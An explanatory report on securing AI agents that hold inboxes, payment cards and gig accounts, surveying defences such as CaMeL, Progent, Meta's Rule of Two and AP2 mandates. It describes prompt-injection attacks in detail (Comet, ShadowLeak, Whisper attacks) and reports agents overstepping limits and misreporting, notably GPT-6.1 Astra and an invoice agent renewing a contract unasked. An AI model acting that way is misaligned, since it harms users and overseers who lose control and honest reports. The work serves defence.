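A user who wants an agent to find a receipt or sort their email has to give it access to their inbox. The agent can then also read reset links, login codes and warnings about changes to other accounts. It can therefore get into accounts that the user never connected to it, for example by using a reset link to choose a new password for an online shop.

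*Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), from the browser maker Brave, demonstrated an attack on Comet, a rival browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment, and the agent followed them when a user asked it to summarise the page. With no further action from the user, it looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, opened the user's Gmail and read the code. It then posted the address and the code in a public reply, where an attacker could have collected them and logged in.

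Browsers normally prevent this kind of theft by keeping websites apart, so that a program on a Reddit page can't read a Gmail page. That separation didn't stop this attack because Comet's agent moved between sites as the user does, with the user's logins. Login codes also expire quickly, so a thief can't use an old one found in an inbox, but Comet's agent had requested a new one.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work, so Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported it a second time. Brave competes with Comet, so it has a commercial interest in finding flaws there, but Perplexity's fixes suggest that the flaw was real. No criminals are known to have used it.

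In September 2025 the security company Radware described ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A single email with hidden instructions could get the agent to search the inbox for personal details and send them to the attacker while it worked on the user's request. Reset codes are also text in emails, so a similar attack could also target them. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published. In October Brave showed that Comet would follow instructions written in an image too faintly for a person to notice. In December OpenAI reported that its own testing had produced an email that got the agent in its Atlas browser to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

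Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5 suggest that newer agents resist such attacks much better, but Anthropic didn't report attempts to steal reset codes separately. An agent working in an inbox is also unusually exposed, because anyone who knows the user's address can email it repeatedly, without waiting for it to visit a particular page.

An agent that can read email but not send it can still leak a reset code if it has another way to pass the code on. In Brave's demonstration, the agent used a Reddit comment. In ShadowLeak, the agent sent the details out by opening a web address.

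An agent could also misuse the inbox without any attacker being involved. Suppose a user asks it to cancel a streaming subscription and it doesn't have the password. It could click on "forgot password", read the email that arrives, choose a new password and cancel the subscription. The user might be pleased, or might later be unable to log in on their television because they don't know the new password. The streaming company would have no reason to suspect anything, because the reset went through the user's own mailbox.

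### Safeguards for account recovery

A company can prevent the model from deciding who owns an account by changing what the reset tool accepts. HTS acted on an email address that the user typed into the conversation. A safer tool would accept only the account name, and ordinary code would look up the address on file and send the link there. The model would have no way to enter a different address, even if a stranger persuaded it to try. Requests to add a new address would go through a separate procedure that requires stronger proof, such as the video selfie.

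None of this would protect someone whose own agent leaks a code. In the Comet demonstration, for example, Perplexity's login system sent the code to the correct address. The safeguard has to be in the user's inbox, where an email tool could withhold messages containing reset links or login codes from the model. The tool would miss some because companies word these messages in many different ways. A more dependable precaution is to use a separate mailbox for recovery and never connect an agent to it.

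Notifying the old email address when an account's address is changed gives the owner a chance to object. Infobae reports that Instagram can send the previous address a message with a link that undoes the change. This works only if somebody reads the message in time. The Obama White House account had been dormant for nine years, so a notice might have gone unread for days. If an agent reads the inbox, an attacker who controls the agent could also have it delete the warning. Sending the notice to the owner's phone as well, through the company's app, would avoid this.

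Notifying an account's owner of a change is more useful if the change is delayed, because otherwise the owner may learn of it only after losing the account. Apple's Stolen Device Protection, for example, makes an iPhone user who is away from familiar places wait an hour before changing their Apple account password. Google may keep sending codes to a user's previous recovery number for seven days after a change, which gives the owner a way to recover the account.

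Delays irritate honest users, who have usually been locked out for some time already. A company could limit this by letting users read and post as soon as they recover an account, while making them wait to change the username or recovery address. Hackers who wanted to resell an Instagram username would then have had to keep control of the account for several days without the owner noticing.

A passkey is a secret key stored on the user's device or in a password manager. It signs logins to one website after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. No code goes through the inbox, so an agent that reads email has no login code to leak. Krebs on Security recommends passkeys and physical security keys as the strongest second login step, though it says even codes sent by text message would probably have stopped the Instagram hackers.

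People lose phones and passkeys, so they still need account recovery. If a site lets users replace a lost passkey by clicking an emailed link, anyone with access to the inbox can still get into the account. To get the full benefit of passkeys, a site has to require something equally strong during recovery, such as a second passkey or a printed backup code. Users who lose those as well may never regain access, so many sites keep the email link.

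People who lose an account also need a human who can restore it. Instagram users whose accounts hackers had stolen told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human for help. 24 Chasa's *Хакери измамиха AI чатбота на Instagram и получиха достъп до чужди профили*, a Bulgarian article that relays the BBC's reporting, says one user complained that an AI had stolen his account and another AI couldn't return it. It also reports that, according to an independent body that handles social media users' complaints in the European Union, Meta almost never responds when the body raises cases of people who say they wrongly lost access to their accounts. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that restoring her account took five to ten minutes, though she may have been lucky or known whom to contact.

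The same problem affects people who haven't been hacked. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes a woman whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta had closed. She paid for faster support and still couldn't get past the chatbot.

Human staff need limits as well, or attackers will ask for a person. If Clorox's allegations are true, a human on the phone can be as easy to get past as HTS was. One way to limit the damage is to require less proof to freeze an account than to hand it over. Staff, or even an agent, could lock an account as soon as someone plausibly reports a theft, and a person could then take a day or two to work out who owns it. A prankster could use this to lock other people out temporarily, but the owners would get their accounts back.

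## Limits on what an agent may do

If an agent can't read the mailbox used for account recovery, it can't leak the reset codes sent there. This is an example of least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. For an agent, the principle applies to both the tools it can call and the inputs it can give them. For example, an agent that pays one electricity bill only needs permission to send one payment to one company.

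Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because often nobody knows at the start what a task will require. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Until the agent opens the email, nobody can tell whether it will need to read other messages or post to Slack. The developer can grant all of that access in advance or let the agent gain access during the task, but in the second case an attacker who can get text into the inbox may try to make the agent expand its access.

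Narrow limits can also allow actions that nobody authorized. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An employee would have checked with someone, and conventional software would have stopped because a renewal matched none of its rules.

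### Four places to enforce a limit

A company that wants its agent to spend no more than $200 a day can write the limit in the prompt, rely on the model's training, check the day's total in the code that runs the "pay" tool, or have the bank decline any payment that would exceed the limit.

A limit in the prompt works only while the model follows it, and an attacker can use injected text to tell the model that the limit no longer applies.

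Training makes a model more likely to stay within its limits, but leaves some chance that it won't. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% of attacks that work.

Code between the model and the payment tool receives only the tool's name and inputs. It adds the requested amount to what the agent has already spent that day and refuses the payment if the total exceeds $200. Because the code never interprets the bill, wording that fools the model can't get a payment over the limit approved, however many times the request is repeated. The limit holds only if the code is correct and every payment goes through it. Incorrect code let Meta's recovery tool send reset links to strangers' addresses, and an agent with a browser already logged in to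 the bank can pay without calling the "pay" tool.

A limit at the bank covers all of these routes and holds even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent. OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. But the bank knows little about the task, so it can't tell that the user wanted only a price. A developer therefore needs both a bank limit on total spending and limits in the code on what the agent can do for a particular task.

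### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its limits. The company had planned to release it in October for complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

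The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for stopping before a task is complete, but that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is a problem for agents that spend money, because the user wants the agent to find a way around a broken checkout page but not a declined card.

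These accounts draw on a single Wall Street Journal report, give no failure rates and don't mention payments. OpenAI found the problem before the public release, which shows that a developer's testing can work. But users can't assume that each new model will respect limits better than the last. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks.

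A spending cap at the bank would stop a model that oversteps its authority as well as one that has been manipulated. The bank's records would also be unaffected if the model misreported its purchases.

### Tokens, agent identities and spending caps

OAuth is a common standard that lets a user give an application access to an online account without sharing the password. The user logs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then gives the application an access token that works only for those scopes. Access tokens often expire within hours, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Many applications also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens over weeks or months. An agent with a refresh token can therefore keep its access long after the first access token expires.

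Scopes are usually broad because each service defines a short list for all its users. Gmail's read-only scope, for instance, covers the whole mailbox, so a user who grants it can't share receipts without also sharing reset codes. A simple payment scope doesn't specify the amount, the payee or the number of payments. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests adds fields for these details, but the service has to support it.

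Even a detailed permission can't restrict an agent to the user's purpose. A token that allows a $90 hotel payment works both for the hotel that suits the user best and for one whose listing manipulated the agent. Permissions also apply to one service at a time, so a mailbox provider can't make access conditional on the agent not holding a bank card.

If an agent logs in as its user, the service's records don't distinguish between them, and the user may have to change their password to shut the agent out. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person it acts for. Each task then gets a token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that each allow one kind of action on one service. The company can cancel the agent's access for one task without interrupting the user or other agents.

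Payments need limits on amounts and recipients. A single-use card number prevents a seller from charging the card again, but the one charge may still be wrong. A limit on each payment allows any number of payments just below it, so the user also needs a daily cap. A payee list restricts who can receive money, even in payments too small for a cap to catch, such as the $3 for the fake software licence. The agent must not be able to edit the list. A payee list suits regular bills better than shopping, since the agent can't buy from a new seller. A mandate can put several of these limits into one signed record.

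An agent with read-only access cannot change data but can still leak it, and the access may not stay read-only. OpenAI warns that an update can add new actions to a connector, and advises companies to block those actions until someone reviews them.

An emergency switch has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials. If the user only shuts the agent down, a token it has already passed to another service may still work. An agent that is still running may carry on negotiating with suppliers by email after the user cancels the card.

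### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, prevents the text an agent reads from changing its plan. Willison had suggested the basic idea in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL would pay an electricity bill like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program to open the bill, extract the account number and amount, and send the payment. It never sees the bill.
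2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the bill's text.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns the account number and amount.
4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the bill. Any value computed from them gets the same label.
5. Before sending the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

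An attacker's sentence in the bill can't add a second payment, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the bill. The sentence can still lead that model to return the attacker's account number, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that would block the payment by forbidding any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

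This rule also blocks payment of the genuine bill, because its account number comes from the same file. Willison describes a compromise for email in which the system sends messages to known, trusted addresses automatically and asks the user before sending to any other address. He worries about how many users could write and maintain such policies, since he finds it hard himself after two decades in application security.

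In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models to measure how much its policy checks reduce task completion. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 37.5% with either model. Five of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the checks, and none of 588 did with them. Most of the protection came from writing the plan first, because in 97 of the benchmark's 144 attack cases the attacker needs a step that the user's task would never include.

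The benchmark understates the danger of false data, although its figures suggest the checks aren't worthwhile. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that alter the values an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone and 23.1% with its policy checks added. CaMeL's near-perfect results therefore don't hold for every kind of attack.

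Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can also lose its labels. When a program inserts an untrusted value into longer text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. They built a successor, Randori, in their own programming language, with a machine-checked proof that labels can't disappear this way. Randori does a trial run on a simulated bank before it acts on the real one. Its plan can also name specific data to trust in advance, such as the contents of a file the user has named.

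Randori completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points because there were only 16 tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the advance declaration of trust, Randori would have blocked both the attack and the user's task. Tracking where data comes from can show that an account number came from the file, but this doesn't expose the attack, because the user had asked the agent to pay whoever was named there.

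CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it runs and can enforce rules about the order of calls. For example, a company could require every program to obtain approval before making a transfer. If a program breaks a rule, the system describes the faulty sequence to the model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because its analysis includes paths that could never occur.

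These limits suit an agent that calls a bank's tools better than one that clicks through shop websites. A program written before the agent sees any page must allow for whatever the pages might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that its plans for computer-use tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

### Progent

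Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a policy engine between the model and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. A rule for rent might allow "pay" only when the recipient is the landlord and the amount is at most $900. Shi and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a policy for the task.
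2. Ordinary code checks every tool call, applying the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them. It blocks any call that matches no rule and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.
3. After a tool call, the language model may propose a new policy based on the result.
4. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

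Approval can come from a person or from settings chosen in advance. In the paper's own tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed changes would have given the agent more access.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. These tests automatically approved every request for more access, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero. GPT-4o is an old model, and neither benchmark's standard attacks adapt to the defence.

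Progent's central guarantee, that an agent can't gain access without approval, offers less protection when the payee is unknown at the start. An agent paying an electricity bill may have to start with a policy that allows payments to any account, because the account number is in the bill. If an attacker has changed the number, the model may propose a policy that allows payments only to the attacker. The solver would correctly classify this policy as narrower than the old one, so it would take effect without anyone's approval. A payee list that the user wrote beforehand would prevent this.

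Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't prevent attacks that stay within the task, such as a seller persuading the agent to choose its product from several valid options. Progent also doesn't yet work for agents that click through graphical interfaces. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It argues that policy updates written by a model rely too much on prompting, and recommends having a separate, isolated model evaluate them.

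Users can help by leaving less for the agent to decide. When *AutoDojo* attacked an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash on the banking tasks, 66.7% of attacks succeeded on the most open-ended requests. The rate fell to 23.2% for requests that left less open and 13.9% for fully specified ones. A request that states the payee and amount also gives Progent's policy writer exact values to put in the rules.

Limiting what an agent may do makes it less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who say their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

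### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a much simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An attacker needs a way to reach the agent, something valuable for it to misuse, and a way for it to act. Removing any one of these prevents the attack. An agent whose task requires all three should therefore not run without supervision, which can be human approval or another reliable form of validation.

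One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details. Meta would require a person to confirm every reservation or deposit. It would also stop the assistant from opening web addresses it had composed itself, since these can carry private data out, as happened in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT.

A shopping agent normally has all three properties, because it reads sellers' pages, holds a card and pays. Under Meta's rule, most payment agents therefore need human approval. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta also warns that a user may confirm an action without checking it.

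Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule's diagram as labelling every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too generous for an agent with properties A and C. If the agent reads strangers' messages and can post jobs, a stranger could use it to recruit people for a fraud without touching any private data. An agent with B and C can do harm without an attacker, by making a mistake or overstepping. Meta states in the text that the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege.

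The rule also treats a card with a $5 limit the same as one with a $5,000 limit. It applies to one session at a time, but many agents keep notes between sessions. Hostile text saved in those notes on Monday could influence a payment on Tuesday, even if the agent reads nothing else untrustworthy that day.

Meta published the rule less than six months before hackers began misusing its account-recovery tool for Instagram. The tool had all three properties, since it took requests from strangers, had power over private accounts and sent out reset links. Its check on the email address might have counted as the "reliable means of validation" the rule requires, but it had a bug.

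### Permissions that undo each other

An agent might have a payment account with a $200 daily cap and a payee list, and an inbox where it can read email but not send it. Each set of limits looks sensible alone.

If the payment company confirms changes by emailing a code, however, the agent can read the code and raise its own spending cap. It could also request a password reset and log in as the user, without any of the limits on its own credential. The agent can also use the payment account to get around the ban on sending email. Many bank transfers carry a short reference that the recipient can read, long enough to hold a six-digit login code, so the agent can send the code with a one-cent payment to anyone the payee list allows.

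*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that if an agent's sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

A payee list can also fail when the agent has an account on a hiring site. The user may approve the site as a payee, but the site passes the money on to whichever worker the agent hires. A fraudster only has to register as a worker and get the agent to choose them.

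To find such combinations, the user or developer can list what the agent has access to, add everything that access could help it obtain, and repeat until nothing new appears. In the example above, the agent can use the inbox to get a reset link, use the link to gain a full login to the payment account, and then change the cap. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as well as each tool alone.

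Dividing the powers among several agents doesn't necessarily help. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used CaMeL to protect three agents: one read a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

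The database agent and the coordinator treated that text as data, but the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Multi-CaMeL is a defence that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are very close on average, but an attacker who knew about the gap left by using CaMeL on each agent could target it. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss is modest with the strongest models.

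### A policy for an agent with a card, an inbox and a gig account

Imagine a caterer who uses an agent to order food, read suppliers' emails and hire helpers for events. Her policy could look like this:

| What the agent has | What it may do | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Spend up to $200 in any 24 hours, at three named suppliers and one hiring site | The card issuer |
| Inbox | Read and draft messages in a separate mailbox for suppliers, which no account uses for recovery | The mailbox provider, and code that blocks sending |
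| Gig account | Post serving, cleaning and delivery jobs from fixed templates, and pay only with the capped card | Code between the agent and the hiring site |
| All three | Use its own credentials, which it can't renew or widen after she revokes them | Each service |

Changing any of the limits in the table requires the caterer's own login, and the login codes go to her phone. Otherwise, the agent could change the limits itself.

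Suppose an attacker gains complete control of the agent, and the caterer takes two days to notice and revoke its access. The most the agent can spend is the daily cap multiplied by the time to revocation:

$200 per day × 2 days = $400

The calculation depends on how the issuer counts a day. If the cap resets at midnight, a 48-hour attack that starts late on Monday falls on three calendar days, so the loss could reach $600. Any other source of money adds to the total. A $300 balance stored on the hiring site would raise the $400 to $700, and a second card with no cap would remove the limit.

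The time to revocation includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for any remaining tokens to expire. Noticing may well take longest, so an alert for every payment is useful. But an agent can spend the full $200 within minutes, so a caterer who reacts within an hour could still lose that much. To reduce the worst case further, she would have to lower the cap and handle more of the large orders herself.

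The $400 limit applies only to money spent through the card. The agent could still promise a worker more than it can pay, or send a guest's home address to someone on the hiring site. If the caterer had let the agent read her main inbox, an attacker could have taken over her other accounts without spending anything.

A cap also does little to prevent harmful hiring, because the work is cheap. The reconnaissance jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman paid a median of $10, so $400 would cover 40 jobs at that price. The caterer's fixed templates would block most such requests, though a delivery job can still send a stranger to someone's door.

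## Signed payment instructions and what they leave open

The caterer's limits work because her card issuer, her mailbox provider and her own software each enforce some of them. A supplier who receives an order from her agent can't see those limits and has to trust that she authorised the order. A mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised, lets the supplier and the payment company check the agent's authority themselves. Researchers have studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, more closely than any other mandate system.

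### AP2's mandates and their names

Version 0.1 of AP2 had three mandates. The user signed an intent mandate, which recorded what they wanted, and the merchant signed a cart mandate, which listed the exact goods and price. The user then approved the cart and signed a payment mandate to authorise the payment.

Google released the current version of AP2, v0.2, in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, each of which can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't yet found, and a closed mandate covers one specific purchase.

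| Version 0.1 | Closest match in version 0.2 | Contents | Who signs in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Open checkout and payment mandates | What the user wants, with conditions such as a budget | The user |
| Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate | The exact goods, price and terms | The user if present, otherwise the agent |
| Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | The amount and payment method for that checkout | The user if present, otherwise the agent |

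The match is only approximate because version 0.1 used an intent mandate even when the user was present. Researchers still often use the older names, including in tests of the new version.

### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes. Under version 0.2, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent searches the merchants' catalogues and puts a $95 pair in a cart.
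2. The merchant signs the final checkout, which commits it to those goods at that price.
3. The agent asks the credential provider, typically a digital wallet, which payment methods the user has, and picks one.
4. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
5. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model, shows the user both mandates and obtains a signature.
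6. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a credential for this payment.
7. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with what it signed, and its payment processor checks the credential and takes the money.

The signature in step 5 can come from the user's own key or from a company that the merchant and credential provider trust to record the user's consent.

If the agent changes the price or swaps the shoes after the user signs, the hashes no longer match and the merchant rejects the purchase. A company has to make these checks with ordinary code, even if it uses a language model to communicate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 works alongside, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

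None of the checks compares the shoes with the user's original request. If the user asked for waterproof shoes and the agent misread the listing, the merchant will still find a valid signature for the pair in the cart. Only the user can notice the mistake, at step 5.

AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, since the user approves the exact purchase anyway. Mandates matter more when the user isn't there to approve it.

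### A purchase in the user's absence

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent first repeats back its interpretation of the request. The user then confirms it on the trusted surface and signs open mandates that set conditions such as the shoe model and maximum price. The mandates also include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

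When the price falls to $95, the merchant signs a checkout as before. The agent then signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the user's open ones. The merchant checks the conditions on the goods, and the credential provider checks those on the payment. To protect the user's privacy, the agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A short expiry would help a user who has forgotten the instruction or changed their mind. A merchant that isn't sure what the user wants can also require the user to return and confirm.

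The merchant and the credential provider can check only the conditions in the mandate. If the conditions are "running shoes, at most $100", any running shoes within that price will satisfy them, including a poorly made pair.

### The card networks, OpenAI and Stripe

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token in place of a card number and limits how the agent may use it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, that the card network still authorises each payment separately, which is cumbersome for frequent small payments. In March 2026 Mastercard also published Verifiable Intent, a standard developed with Google for proving afterwards what a user authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) note in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that such proof can help settle a dispute but can't prevent the payment.

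Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has agents sign their requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot.

OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, 13 days after Google announced AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison of agent payment systems, describes the OpenAI and Stripe protocol as connecting a language model directly to a merchant's checkout, with Stripe handling the payment through a shared payment token. The design is narrower than AP2, which doesn't depend on one payment company.

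These schemes can establish who the agent is or what it may spend, but they can't show that it chose the right product.

### x402 and the personal data it transmits

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay for a web page or a piece of data without an account or a card. When the agent requests the page, the server replies with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required", 402. The agent signs a transfer in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady value, and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain, and the server delivers the page. AP2 can use x402 as a payment method, and its developers publish a sample that does.

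In x402 itself, the server sets the terms and nothing records what the user wanted. A dishonest server can quote an inflated price, and an agent without a spending limit may pay it.

x402 can also expose personal data. Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, explains that each payment carries the address of the page, a description and a reason. An agent fetching a medical record might therefore send a patient's name to both the server and the facilitator. Neither company usually has an agreement with the agent's operator about what it may do with the data. AP2 splits information between the parties partly to avoid this.

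Stantchev built a filter that removes personal data before the agent sends the payment. In a test on 2,000 synthetic payments, 97.2% of what it flagged was personal data. Its overall score, an F1 of 0.898, implies that it missed about one in six items of personal data. Names were hard to recognise inside web addresses, which have no surrounding sentence. The test doesn't show how often real x402 payments contain personal data, because Stantchev chose how much to include in the synthetic ones.

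Stantchev also warns that a thief could submit a stolen payment token a second time, because x402 has no single-use number of its own. This may overstate the danger, since the signed transfers that facilitators commonly use contain such a number and the blockchain checks it.

### Whisper attacks on AP2

A signature proves that nobody has altered a transaction since it was signed. But the agent reads sellers' product descriptions before anyone signs, so a prompt injection in one of them can affect what the agent puts in the cart.

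In January, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) published *Whispers of Wealth*, the first study of such attacks on AP2. They built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and always asked it to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In ten trials without the instruction, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. In a different attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials.

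Ten trials of one task can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 51%. A high ranking also does not necessarily lead to a purchase, and only six of the ten manipulated rankings clearly conflicted with what the user wanted.

In September 2026 Louck and colleagues published a much larger study. They ran the sample shopping agent that comes with version 0.2 and tested three attacks, using synthetic accounts and a malicious merchant. They assumed that the merchant controls the text it returns, the order of its listings and the contents of any cart it signs, but not the user's request, the user's wallet or the model.

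| Attack | What the merchant's text gets the agent to do | Default model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | Build a cart with the wrong item, price or payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Choose a more expensive product because of a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

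The percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because they were measured on different models. Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23.3% of trials on the sample agent's original default model, but much more often on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The researchers also improved their wording as they went. Vault Whisper succeeded 32% of the time in the first round, 60% in the second and 90% in the third, while Branded Whisper rose from 14% to 56%. A real attacker could practise the same way, since the sample agent is public.

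Vault Whisper reveals a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not the full card number. Louck and colleagues reported the flaw to AP2's vendor, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug but hadn't fixed it when the paper was written.

Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models in the study and in two agent systems unrelated to AP2. It also worked on Google's consumer assistant, but only when the false claim came from a web page. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials in which the researchers pasted it into the chat. When they had it fetch a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, and it never did so when the page lacked the claim. Whatever protection Google had added seems to have covered text from the user but not text from the web, where a dishonest merchant would put the claim.

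### Why a false claim is harder to refuse than an instruction

Suppose a shop sells one pair of shoes for $90 and another for $140, and its listing falsely says that the manufacturer has discontinued the cheaper pair and replaced it with the $140 pair. A model trained to ignore commands in product descriptions would still have no reason to ignore this claim, because it contains no command.

The agent also needs to believe some of what merchants write. A shop is normally the best source on its own stock, and an agent that ignored out-of-stock notices would keep trying to buy unavailable products. A false notice could have exactly the same wording as a true one, so the agent can detect it only by checking the claim.

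The test results fit this explanation. Recent Claude Opus models followed an injected instruction to promote a product in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios. When the text instead presented a false fact, 27 models from six organisations acted on it 71.8% of the time. The researchers tested both forms on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction worked in seven of 90 scenarios (about 8%) and the false fact in nine of 32 (about 28%). The two sets of scenarios differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

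Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. Selection Whisper succeeded against it only 1.2% of the time (plausible range 0.2% to 6.5%). In the replies that Louck and colleagues read, it declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third product.

The researchers conclude that developers can probably train this behaviour, though they don't identify what in Anthropic's training produced it. General ability doesn't seem to be enough to stop the attack, which succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time and against Google's larger Pro models more than 60% of the time. A merchant that lied in the listing can also lie when asked, so trying to put the cheaper shoes in the cart would be a better check than asking.

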